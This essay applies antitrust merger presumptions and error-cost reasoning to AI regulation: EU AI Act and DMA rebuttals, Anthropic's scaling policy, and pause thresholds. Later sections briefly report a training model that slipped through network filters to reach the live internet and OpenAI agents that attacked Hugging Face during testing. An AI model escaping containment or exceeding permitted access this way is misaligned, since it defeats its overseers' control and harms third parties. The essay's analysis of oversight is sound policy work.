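In 1989 Tamrock, a Finnish maker of drilling rigs for underground mines, agreed to buy Secoma, a French competitor owned by Baker Hughes. According to the Department of Justice, Tamrock sold 42 of these rigs in the United States from 1986 to 1988, Atlas Copco 26, Secoma 18 and Gardner-Denver 17. On these figures the merged company would have had 58 per cent of sales, and the HHI would have risen by about 1,425 points to 4,300. Under today's guidelines, the presumption against a merger requires a rise of only 100 points.

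The government sued and lost, then lost again in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *U.S. v. Baker Hughes Inc* (1990). Clarence Thomas, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion, which described a merger case in three steps. First, the government shows that the merger would lead to undue concentration, which creates a presumption of harm. The companies then have to produce evidence against the presumption. If they succeed, the government must produce more evidence of harm. The burden of persuading the court stays with the government throughout.

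The trial judge set out the companies' evidence in *United States v. Baker Hughes Inc* (District Court, District of Columbia, 1990). So few rigs were sold that one order could noticeably change a company's market share. The buyers were large mining companies that asked two or three suppliers to bid, often for orders worth more than a million dollars. Two American manufacturers, Ingersoll-Rand and Cannon, had each just made a sale, and several foreign manufacturers were already selling in Canada.

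Some of the evidence supported the government. The judge found little sign that the manufacturers in Canada had firm plans to enter the American market, and the head of one said his company would probably give up trying if the merger went ahead. A Tamrock memo said that buying Secoma would let the company "manipulate the market more effectively", though the judge thought this referred to other countries. He expected the merger to reduce competition at first, but not substantially, and new sellers to arrive later. The government offered no further evidence of harm, so it failed at the third step.

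On appeal, the government argued that companies could rebut the presumption only by clearly showing that new competitors would enter quickly and effectively. Thomas rejected this because entry was only one of several relevant facts and the Supreme Court had not relied on it in *General Dynamics*. He also thought that requiring a "clear showing" would in effect move the burden of persuasion to the companies. The Supreme Court had used almost those words in the Philadelphia case, but the D.C. Circuit held that the Supreme Court's later decisions had made rebuttal easier.

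The companies' argument that their market shares were unstable was weaker than it looks, because their combined share barely changed. In 1989 Secoma sold about nine jumbos, the rigs that drill into the face of a tunnel, and Tamrock about seven, so the smaller company had overtaken the larger. But together they sold 16 of about 28, or 57 per cent, almost the same as their combined share of all rigs in the three years before. The better evidence was that buyers could invite new suppliers to bid if Tamrock raised its prices.

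### Why a stronger presumption needs a stronger rebuttal

The D.C. Circuit also adopted a sliding scale, under which companies need more evidence to answer a more convincing opening case from the government. The economist Steven Salop explains why this is rational in *The Evolution and Vitality of Merger Presumptions* (Salop, 2015). He treats a presumption as a court's estimate before it hears the evidence, and uses Bayes' law, the probability rule for revising an estimate given new information.

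Suppose that 100 mergers above some market-share line go to trial, that 80 of them are harmful, and that the evidence points to the wrong answer a quarter of the time. Then 20 of the 80 harmful mergers will look harmless, as will 15 of the 20 harmless ones. Of the 35 mergers that look harmless, 20 (57 per cent) are harmful, so a judge should block a merger even when the evidence at trial suggests it is harmless.

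| How often the evidence is wrong | Harmful mergers that look harmless | Harmless mergers that look harmless | Chance that a merger that looks harmless is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 43% |
| 20% | 16 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 50% |
| 10% | 8 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 69% |

The threshold is 20 per cent because the presumption alone is wrong 20 per cent of the time. In general, if a fraction h of the mergers is harmful and the evidence is wrong with probability e, then a fraction h × e of all the mergers is harmful but looks harmless, and a fraction (1 − h)(1 − e) is harmless and looks harmless. The second fraction is larger only when e is less than 1 − h, the presumption's error rate.

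Weaker evidence can rebut a weaker presumption. Suppose only 60 of the 100 mergers were harmful. Evidence that was wrong a quarter of the time, which was too weak to rebut the first presumption, would make 15 harmful and 30 harmless mergers look harmless. Most of the mergers that looked harmless would be harmless, so the judge should allow them.

The D.C. Circuit used the scale in the 2001 baby food case, in which the merger would have left two leading firms. The companies argued that those firms would find it hard to coordinate their prices. Salop notes that, because concentration was so high, the court wanted them to show that coordination would be harder than in other industries. The FTC was also more likely to challenge a merger when the companies' combined market share was higher. Salop cites a study of mergers that the FTC investigated between 1993 and 2010 because the merged company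 might raise prices without coordinating with rivals. The FTC challenged 32 per cent of those with combined shares below 45 per cent, 63 per cent of those with shares between 45 and 60 per cent, and more than 75 per cent of those with shares above 60 per cent.

By Salop's reasoning, if the available evidence could never be reliable enough, the court would make fewer mistakes by refusing to hear it, and the presumption would become a fixed rule. If the presumption were little better than a guess, the court should rely on the evidence instead and inquire fully into every merger. A rebuttable presumption has an advantage over full inquiries because it gives companies with poor evidence little reason to go to trial.

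The arithmetic assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, and it requires a figure that nobody has. Salop chose 80 per cent as an illustration, and says the actual evidence supports a "moderate" presumption. Joshua Wright doubts that the figure exceeds even 50 per cent at the Supreme Court's threshold. Judges can use the sliding scale to decide which of two mergers needs the stronger rebuttal, but not how strong either rebuttal must be.

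### Europe's presumption for large AI models

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers (developers) of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Article 51 places a model in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities.

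The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. Providers can know early because they allocate computing before training starts, according to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, they may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with the notification to show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it must reject them and the extra duties apply.

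Suppose a company plans a model with 250 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data. By the usual approximation, training will take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (6 × 250 billion × 20 trillion), three times the threshold. If the run lasts 90 days at a steady rate, it will pass 10²⁵ on day 30. But the company knows this as soon as it settles the plan, so the two weeks it has to notify the Commission may run out before training begins. The law firm Orrick, in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), confirms that the Commission can expect notification before training is complete.

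The company thinks its model will fall well short of the leading ones because it is using most of the data to teach the model to translate between 200 languages. It cannot test the model before building it, but it can train small versions on the same data, show that they are poor at science and programming, and project the trend to full size. The Commission would have to decide how far to trust that projection, since a large model can have abilities that the small ones lacked. It might also ask whether a little further training could add the missing skills.

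If the Commission accepts the company's arguments, the company has only the ordinary duties for general-purpose models. Orrick reports that the company has the burden of rebutting the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities. This suggests that the company should argue about what the model can do. Pointing to excellent filters on a very capable model would probably not succeed, although a case-by-case assessment would give the filters weight.

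A company that stayed below the threshold, at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would face no presumption, but the Commission could still designate its model. It can do so on its own initiative or after a panel of scientists alerts it, according to the Act's text on Hannes Snellman's site. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality of the data, test results and the number of users. The Commission has to justify the designation, much as someone has to prove that a Californian driver below the speed limit was driving dangerously. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

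The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties only on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Courts have had longer to consider an earlier EU law that uses almost the same words.

### TikTok, iMessage and Bing

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large technology companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers. LexBlog lists three conditions for being a gatekeeper: a significant impact on the EU market, a service that is an important gateway between businesses and users, and an entrenched position. Article 3 sets numerical thresholds at which a company is presumed to meet each condition. For the first, the threshold is annual EU turnover of 7.5 billion euros or a market value of 75 billion euros. For the second, it is 45 million monthly users and 10,000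 yearly business users of the service in the EU. For the third, the service must have had that many users for three years.

A company above these thresholds may also present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, it is not a gatekeeper, but these must "manifestly call into question" the DMA's presumptions. The Commission designated ByteDance, TikTok's owner, a gatekeeper in September 2023. ByteDance asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and the court dismissed the case on 17 July 2024, eight months after it began, as Lawyers Week's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance (TikTok)* (2024) reports. ByteDance had presented TikTok as a challenger to established platforms, but the court replied that TikTok had grown within a few years to about half the size of Facebook and Instagram.

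ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which heard the case on 12 May 2026. ByteDance's lawyer said that 70 to 80 per cent of TikTok users also use several other platforms, so businesses can reach them elsewhere. A lawyer for the Commission answered that particular groups may still depend on TikTok (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). By ByteDance's figure, 20 to 30 per cent of users do not use several other platforms, which would be 9 to 13.5 million people for a service with the minimum 45 million users.

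The appeal is mainly about how strong a rebuttal has to be. Crofts (2026) reports in *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status* that ByteDance told the judges it only had to "call into question" its gatekeeper status, not disprove it. The General Court had required "a high degree of plausibility". On 15 October Advocate General Biondi, whose advice does not bind the Court of Justice, proposed keeping that standard and dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, quotes Biondi as requiring arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". The Court appears not to have ruled yet.

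Schrepel, who studies competition law, objects that this reverses the ordinary European rules on dominant companies. Under those rules, the authority has to prove its case and a company can bring new evidence even in court, whereas Biondi reads the DMA as requiring the company to provide everything with its notification. But Biondi also says that if a company's arguments are good enough, the Commission "cannot reject those arguments without opening a market investigation".

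Other companies have rebutted the presumption. In September 2023 the Commission immediately accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser were not gateways, though all three were above the thresholds. It investigated Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service for five months before deciding not to designate them. ByteDance itself won the same argument in 2024 for TikTok's advertising service. Stanciuc (2026), in *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*, reports that the Edge decision survived a rival browser maker's challenge in September.

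Microsoft could argue that user numbers were a poor measure of how much businesses depended on Bing and Edge. Both easily pass 45 million users because Windows puts them in front of so many people, but most businesses that want to reach searchers go to Google. This resembles the coal company's defence in *General Dynamics*, where past sales figures were accurate but a poor guide to future competition. TikTok's user numbers were not misleading in this way, so ByteDance had to argue that a service with that many active users was still easy to do without, which is harder to show.

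Apple instead disputed how the Commission should count its App Store, arguing that the versions for different devices were separate services. This could have put some of them below the thresholds. The General Court rejected the argument in July 2026 because all the versions connect app developers with users, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Companies in merger cases dispute market definition for a similar reason, since the definition can determine whether they fall below a threshold.

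### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

A company can also apply a presumption to itself. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 14 May 2025 required a full assessment of any model notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. One test for this was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing. Anthropic then had to show that the model was far enough below each capability threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold.

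Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third-level safeguards, known as ASL-3. It had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it had been able to rule this out for every earlier model, and could not for Opus 4.

When evidence is uncertain, the decision can depend on what has to be proved. In a hypothetical trial, novices with a model do 2.2 times as well at some laboratory task as those without it, but the groups are small, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.4. If the threshold is a tripling of novices' success, the trial can't prove either that the model crossed it or that it didn't, because the range includes figures below and above 3. As with the coal miner's medical evidence, the same trial therefore supports opposite decisions depending on who bears the burden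 of proof, and Anthropic had settled in advance that doubt would count against the model.

Anthropic could make that choice because the consequence was moderate. The safeguards had to resist persistent attempts at misuse and stop attackers other than governments from stealing the model's parameters. If the presumption was wrong, Anthropic had spent money on unnecessary security and the model had refused some biologists' questions, but customers could still use it.

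Anthropic's policy put the burden of persuasion on the company, whereas the D.C. Circuit left it with the government. But no outsider decided whether Anthropic had met that burden. Its own staff had to prove that a model was below the threshold and also judge the proof, so the policy's strictness depended on their willingness to admit doubt. They admitted doubt about Opus 4. Nine months later, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the automated research threshold, relying partly on assessments that it called subjective.

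### When rebuttal is too easy or too hard

If a company could defeat a presumption just by raising doubts, the presumption would add little more than paperwork. This danger is greater for AI models than for mergers because a developer can make a model look weak by testing it badly. Suppose a model completes a step of a cyberattack in one attempt out of ten. A tester who allows one attempt will record a 10 per cent success rate. If the tester allows 20 independent attempts, the model will succeed at least once 88 per cent of the time. Both results are accurate, but only the second is relevant when an attacker can keep trying. A regulator that accepts test results as a rebuttal therefore has to specify how hard the developer must try to make the model succeed.

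Courts made the opposite mistake after 1963. Salop recounts that they made it very hard for companies to rebut the presumption against mergers. If no company can rebut that presumption, it bans every merger above the threshold. The same rigidity would do less damage under the AI Act, because providers could still sell their models even if the Commission rejected every argument. The 10²⁵ threshold would become a fixed trigger for testing and reporting. A demanding standard is therefore easier to justify there than it would be if crossing the threshold stopped a release.

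Timing can prevent a company from rebutting a presumption even when the standard is reasonable. Article 52, like the DMA, provides for companies to submit their arguments with the notification. If courts read it as Biondi reads the DMA, the company with the translation model would have to make its whole case before training and could not later add the test results that would settle the question. By contrast, TikTok already had users and a history when ByteDance made its arguments. The Commission could avoid this problem by treating an early rejection as provisional and reconsidering it once the provider can test the finished model.

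The proportion of rebuttals that succeed is a poor guide to whether the standard is right, as with Wright and Ginsburg's count of merger cases. Under the DMA, companies choose which services to contest, and they are likely to choose those for which the numbers are most misleading. A high success rate could mean that the Commission is lenient, or that companies with weak arguments did not try to rebut.

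## Which mistakes cost more

How much evidence a company should need to overturn a presumption depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A court or regulator makes a false positive when it stops something harmless and a false negative when it clears something harmful. Salop treated the two as equally bad in his arithmetic. Antitrust scholars have argued for forty years about whether they are, and for AI models the difference in harm could be enormous.

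### Monopolies and bad precedents

Easterbrook (1984), in *Limits of Antitrust*, argued that courts should worry more about false positives than false negatives. If a court wrongly lets a company build a monopoly, the company raises its prices, and the high prices attract new competitors who bring them down. If a court condemns a useful practice, other companies have to avoid it too, and no market process brings it back. The benefits, he wrote, "may be lost for good". He worried most about the Supreme Court, because nothing automatically removes its mistaken decisions. He conceded that competitors might take a long time to arrive, and thought the purpose of antitrust was to speed their arrival.

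The argument depends on how long each mistake lasts. If a monopoly costs customers 10 million dollars a year and new competitors end it after five years, the loss is 50 million. If a practice that would have saved customers the same amount each year stays forbidden for 30 years, the loss is 300 million. If both mistakes last ten years, they cost the same.

Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis*, accepted this way of reasoning but disputed how long market power lasts. Easterbrook's followers had pointed to near-monopolies that eventually faded, such as IBM, Kodak and Xerox, but Baker replied that these had generally lasted for decades. He also cited a study of 81 international cartels convicted since 1990, which had lasted more than eight years on average. Antitrust authorities ended four out of five of them, so many would probably have lasted longer otherwise. High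 prices do not always attract competitors, because they may expect prices to fall as soon as they enter the market, and a dominant company can also work to keep them out.

Bad precedents, by contrast, can disappear fairly quickly. After ten years, the Supreme Court overruled its 1967 *Schwinn* decision, which had condemned certain limits on where dealers could resell a manufacturer's goods. Baker's other main example, *Appalachian Coals*, lasted seven years, but it is less useful against Easterbrook because the Court's mistake there was letting competing coal producers sell through a joint agency. The Court has never overruled *Von's Grocery*, but lower courts stopped following it, partly by relying on *General Dynamics*.

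A precedent can affect far more companies than one cartel does, which supports Easterbrook's argument. But courts also set precedents when they wrongly allow something. For about a decade, American appeals courts let drug companies settle patent disputes by paying the makers of cheaper copies to stay off the market. Baker cites an FTC estimate that these deals cost consumers about $3.5 billion a year. The Supreme Court corrected the appeals courts in 2013. Baker's evidence removes the main reason for assuming that false negatives are the less harmful mistake in antitrust, though it doesn't prove that they are the more harmful one.

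### Catastrophes and delays

In Easterbrook's account, monopolies correct themselves because high prices attract competitors. Competition can correct some harm from AI in the same way. If a model gives bad legal advice, its users can switch to a better one, and the developer has a strong reason to fix it. But competition cannot undo deaths from a biological weapon. Baker's figures on cartels do not apply to permanent harm, since they measure how long a harm lasts before it ends. His warning against relying on self-correction applies even more strongly when the harm is permanent.

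Easterbrook also argues that wrongly forbidden things stay forbidden. OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October 2026 shows that a stop can be brief. OpenAI paused after a model that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web during training found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI said it would resume once it had checked that the gap was closed and had tested the system further.

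The gap was real, so this pause was not a false positive, but it shows that a developer can reverse a stop quickly when it knows what has to change. OpenAI also had the power to end the pause and a strong commercial reason to do so. A legislature that bans a class of models may have neither the time nor the motive to reconsider. The developers would complain, but the people who would have benefited from a model nobody built would not know what they had missed. Easterbrook's worry therefore applies better to permanent bans than to delays.

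Ending a delay does not recover the lost time, either. If a model would help researchers find a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, a six-week delay means about 1,150 more deaths, which are as permanent as any that a dangerous model causes. But the harm from a delay builds up week by week, so a developer or regulator can end the delay when better evidence arrives, whereas a catastrophe may happen all at once.

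### The probability at which to stop

These costs can be turned into a threshold. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, FP the cost of stopping a safe model and FN the cost of releasing a dangerous one. Releasing the model has an expected cost of p × FN. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × FP, because the stop is a mistake only if the model was safe. Stopping is therefore cheaper when p × FN is greater than (1 − p) × FP, or

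p > FP / (FP + FN)

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. Joshua Wright applied this test to the 30 per cent presumption. If Easterbrook were right and a false positive did three times as much harm as a false negative, the threshold would be 75 per cent. If releasing a dangerous AI model did 99 times as much harm as stopping a safe one, the threshold would be 1 per cent.

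At that ratio, a regulator should stop a model that is 98 per cent likely to be safe. Of every 100 such models it stopped, 98 would be harmless. Their developers could truthfully say that nearly every stop was a mistake, but the regulator would still have been right to stop all 100.

The threshold also depends on what the regulator does to the model. Suppose a safe model produces 1 unit of benefit a week and releasing a dangerous one does 1,000 units of harm. A six-week delay is justified if the probability that the model is dangerous is at least 0.6 per cent (6 ÷ 1,006), as long as six weeks are enough to find and fix the danger. For a two-year ban, the probability must be at least 9.4 per cent (104 ÷ 1,104). A regulator with both options can therefore delay a model on weak evidence and ban it only when the evidence is stronger.

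The formula becomes much less useful when the estimated harm from a catastrophe is enormous. If FN is a million times FP, the threshold is about one in a million. Current tests cannot show that any new model's risk is below that threshold, so the regulator would have to stop them all. Opponents of such a ban can accept the formula and still dispute the estimate of harm, or argue that stopping the models also carries a small chance of a very large loss, such as a cure that nobody finds. Baker warned that, even with good intentions, it is hard to be confident that any particular legal rule minimises the losses from errors.

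### A comparison of 100 invented models

A fixed trigger usually takes fewer resources to apply than a full assessment, but the assessment should lead to fewer mistakes. Whether the extra accuracy justifies the extra resources depends on the numbers. All the numbers in this example are invented to show how the calculation works.

Five of the 100 models are dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model counts as a loss of 100, and stopping a safe one counts as a loss of 1. The trigger catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models but also stops 20 per cent of the safe ones, and applying it adds a loss of 0.02 per model. The assessment catches 95 per cent of the dangerous models and stops 8 per cent of the safe ones, and applying it adds a loss of 0.1 per model. In the last row, slanted evidence lowers the share of dangerous models the assessment catches to 70 per cent.

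| Method | Cost of missed dangers | Cost of wrongful stops | Cost of deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Stop every model | 0 | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Trigger | 50 | 19 | 2 | 71 |
| Assessment | 25 | 7.6 | 10 | 42.6 |
| Assessment with slanted evidence | 150 | 7.6 | 10 | 167.6 |

The honest assessment has a much lower total cost than the trigger, even though it costs five times as much to carry out, mostly because it misses fewer dangerous models. This advantage shrinks quickly if its catch rate falls. At a catch rate c, the assessment costs 500 × (1 − c) for the dangers it misses, plus 17.6 for everything else, so it matches the trigger's total of 71 when c is about 89 per cent. Someone choosing between the two methods would therefore need to know whether slanted evidence could lower its catch rate by six percentage points. This comparison does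 not cover why evidence becomes slanted or how accurate real triggers are.

With slanted evidence, the assessment does worse than stopping every model. After an honest assessment, an average of 87.65 models pass and 0.25 of them are dangerous, or about 0.3 per cent. After a slanted one, 88.9 pass and 1.5 are dangerous, or 1.7 per cent. With these costs, the formula gives a threshold for stopping a model of just under 1 per cent (1 ÷ 101), so a regulator that knew about the slant should refuse to release even the models that passed.

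In this example, using the trigger only to choose which models to assess gives a total of 78.4, which is worse than using either method alone. It saves money on assessments and almost eliminates wrongful stops, but both methods have to catch a dangerous model before anyone stops it. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, the combined catch rate falls to 85.5 per cent.

The result is better if either method alone can stop a model. The total is then 39.6 with honest evidence and only 52.1 with slanted evidence, because the trigger still catches most of the dangerous models that the assessment misses. However, this rule also stops about a quarter of the safe models. The benefit would be smaller if both methods tended to miss the same models.

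The ranking also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If a missed danger did only 1 unit of harm, the same as a wrongful stop, the total harm would be 5 units if every model were released, 17.9 under the honest assessment and 21.5 under the trigger, so neither method would be worth using. Much of the disagreement over how strictly to control AI may therefore be about how bad the worst outcomes are, which better tests would not settle.

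The table leaves out how developers respond to the rules. Baker gives the example of a very harsh penalty for parking in front of a fire hydrant. Nobody would park there, so courts would never convict the wrong driver, but a doctor who needed the space to save a patient would stay away too. Similarly, a strict AI trigger could lead companies to abandon safe models before training them, and a count of wrongly stopped models would not include the abandoned ones. Baker also notes that more false positives can weaken deterrence, because companies gain less from staying within the law. If a trigger stops models regardless of their safeguards, a developer has less reason to build good safeguards.

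### What a wrongful stop costs

The table gives a wrongful stop a cost of 1 however useful the model is, but the actual loss includes the benefits that people miss out on. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* lists faster scientific discovery, help in finding treatments, new businesses and better defences against cyberattacks. People lose more when the model does something new than when it slightly improves on its predecessor, because users of the predecessor lose little by waiting. A wrongful stop may still bring some benefit. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that focusing more on safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

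A developer that stops may also lose ground to competitors. OpenAI said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Competitors do not necessarily stop too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced an earlier pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one. Governments make a similar argument about other countries. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

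If competitors release equally dangerous models anyway, stopping one model prevents less harm, which raises the threshold for stopping. If stopping prevents only a tenth of the harm, a ratio of 1 to 99 becomes 1 to 9.9, and the threshold rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent (1 ÷ 10.9). A developer with a model that is 5 per cent likely to be dangerous would release it. If all its competitors made the same calculation, they would release theirs too, which is the collective-action problem that Anthropic described.

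The hardest harm to estimate is the loss of defensive uses, because the abilities that help an attacker often help the defender. A model that finds unknown security flaws can help a software company repair them. According to a headline listed in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to defend itself against the attack by OpenAI's agents. If a regulator had kept every model with such skills off the market, the attack could still have happened, because it didn't require OpenAI to release its agents, but the defenders would have had less help.

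The harm from delaying a model's release depends partly on who can use it in the meantime. Axios reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models to selected partners first. If those partners include the companies that maintain widely used software, they can start repairing flaws before most attackers get the model. This preserves part of the model's benefit, so delaying access for everyone else does less harm and is justified on weaker evidence of danger. Some risk remains, because a partner can misuse the model or let someone steal it.

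### Harm before anyone decides on a release

The attack on Hugging Face happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' skill at cyberattacks and before anyone had decided whether to release the models involved. Even a correct decision about release would have come too late to prevent the attack, and so would a capability threshold that applied only after the tests were complete.

The comparison of 100 models also left out the cost of incidents like this one. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to give it the chance to do dangerous things. If each assessment carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident as harmful as releasing a dangerous model, the cost of assessing each model would rise by 0.1. That would double the cost of deciding and raise the assessment's total from 42.6 to 52.6. The trigger's total would stay at 71 if it relied on training compute, but a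 capability threshold also requires tests, which can cause the same kind of accident. Better containment lowers this cost for both assessments and capability thresholds.

Staff can apply the decision rule while a model is still being trained or tested. Interrupting a run for a few hours does far less harm than delaying a release, so it requires much less evidence. If an undetected break-in does 1,000 times as much harm as an interruption, staff should interrupt the run when the probability of a break-in is above about 0.1 per cent. An alert meets that threshold even if 99 of every 100 alerts are false.

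OpenAI adopted a procedure of this kind after the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that the company's new monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation at once. The burden of proof is on those who want to continue, which suits a pause that does little harm and is easy to reverse. But the procedure works only if the monitoring raises an alert, and Fortune cautions that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal its real goals. OpenAI had made a similar assumption in September, when it expected its monitoring to detect any agent that reached the live internet.

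## How well market shares and AI triggers predict harm

In the comparison of 100 invented models, a difference of six percentage points in accuracy determined whether the trigger or the assessment performed better. Real error rates are hard to find. Economists can at least check what happened to prices after a merger. AI triggers are meant to prevent catastrophes, which are too rare for anyone to calculate error rates from them. Researchers have therefore studied the steps towards a catastrophe: whether more computing makes a model more capable, and whether a more capable model lets a person do something dangerous.

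### Prices after a merger

Economists call a study of a completed merger a retrospective. They compare the change in the merging companies' prices with the change in prices that the merger should not have affected. If two detergent makers merge and their prices then rise by 6 per cent in cities where they used to compete and by 2 per cent in cities where they did not, the merger probably accounts for the difference of 4 percentage points.

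John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, collected these studies in a 2015 book, *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, which covered 42 mergers and a few looser arrangements such as joint ventures. To test the structural presumption, he then matched about 40 studied mergers to the number of significant competitors left afterwards (firms with roughly 10 per cent of the market or more). The middle column below comes from Kwoka's *Structural presumption in U.S. merger control policy would strengthen modern antitrust enforcement*, and the last column from Kwoka (2017), *U.S. antitrust and competition policy amid the new merger wave*.

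| Significant competitors left | Studied mergers after which prices rose | FTC investigations that led to action, 1996–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | 100% | 64–98% |
| Five | 100% | 35% |
| Six | 80% | 12% |
| Seven | 50% | 24% |

Prices rose after nearly 95 per cent of the mergers that left six or fewer significant competitors. Kwoka concluded that a presumption against such mergers "would make few errors". The FTC had been moving away from such a presumption, and from 2008 to 2011 it took no action in any market with more than four significant competitors left.

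These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the whole table covers only about 40 mergers. A figure of 80 per cent could mean four mergers out of five. Two FTC economists, Vita and Osinski, had already criticised the book on which the test builds in *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*. In a passage that Abbott (2017) quotes in *FTC Economists’ Paper Discredits Claims of Inappropriately “Weak” Merger Enforcement*, they object that Kwoka relied on a few studies of a "small and unrepresentative set of industries". Vita and Osinski worked for one of the agencies whose record Kwoka criticised, but by Vita's count FTC economists had also written or co-written 14 of the 27 studies of individual mergers that Kwoka used.

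Their statistical complaint is more serious. Kwoka averaged the studies without giving more weight to the more precise ones, and did not calculate how uncertain the averages were. Suppose one study finds that a merger raised prices by 10 per cent, with a standard error of 5 points, and another finds a rise of 1 per cent, with a standard error of 1 point. The simple average is 5.5 per cent. Weighting each study by its precision (one divided by the squared standard error) gives an average of 1.3 per cent, and the true figure could easily be zero. Kwoka replied that this method did not suit economics. Vita (2018), in *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, answered by quoting the textbook Kwoka said he had followed, which recommends the method.

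Vita and Osinski mainly criticized Kwoka's claim that negotiated remedies fail, which rested on six mergers where the companies sold part of the business and four where they promised to behave in certain ways. They did not address his test of the presumption, but that test draws on the same kind of studies and counts price rises without showing how large or how certain each one was. The test gives some support to a presumption against mergers that leave five or fewer significant competitors, though it can't establish an error rate.

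*Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, 2023) studies a comprehensive set of mergers between makers of packaged consumer goods, the food and household products that supermarkets sell, rather than just the mergers that had attracted economists' interest. It uses shops' scanner records to track how prices, quantities and product ranges changed. According to NBER's *Mergers in Consumer Packaged Goods and Consumer Prices*, the 2023 version covers 50 deals, each worth at least $280 million, which affected 126 product markets.

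On average, prices hardly moved. Estimates of the average change in the latest version, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2026, range from a fall of 0.6 per cent to a rise of 1.0 per cent. But the effects varied widely between mergers, with a standard deviation of 4.0 to 7.5 percentage points. If they followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, about one merger in six would raise prices by more than 5 per cent, and about one in six would lower them by more than 5 per cent.

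The estimates also changed between versions of *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*. An earlier version found an average rise of 1.5 per cent.

This is far from Kwoka's 95 per cent, but Kwoka's figure covers mergers that left few competitors, while the consumer-goods sample includes large mergers in all sorts of markets. The presumption depends on price rises being concentrated among the mergers above the threshold. In the 2023 version, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that price changes correlated with the screens in the agencies' guidelines. That is good evidence that the thresholds sort mergers better than chance, but it doesn't show that harm is more likely than not above a 30 per cent share, which is the proof Joshua Wright demands.

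### The mergers nobody can observe

A retrospective can only cover mergers that happened. If agencies block the most harmful mergers, the ones left to study are milder.

Suppose companies propose 100 mergers above some threshold, and 60 of them would raise prices. The agencies block 40, including 35 that would have raised prices. Of the 60 that go ahead, 25 raise prices, or 42 per cent. An economist who studied only the completed mergers would conclude that most mergers above the threshold were harmless, even though most of the 100 proposed would have raised prices.

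Researchers' choice of mergers can bias the figure in the other direction, because they tend to study mergers that made the news or left good data. If they pick 20 of the 60 and 15 of those were harmful, they will report a rate of 75 per cent. Both studies could have faultless methods, even though the true rate of 60 per cent lies between their results. Studies also miss mergers that companies never proposed because their lawyers advised against them.

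Studying a comprehensive set of deals avoids selection by researchers, but the agencies still influence which mergers go through. To account for this, Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model of enforcement and estimated the policy that would best explain the pattern they saw. They found that the agencies act as if they challenge a merger when they expect it to raise prices by more than about 4.8 to 6.3 per cent. An earlier version of the paper put this threshold at 8 to 9 per cent. In the model, stricter enforcement would stop more of the mergers that raise prices and hardly any more of those that lower them, but it would give the agencies much more work.

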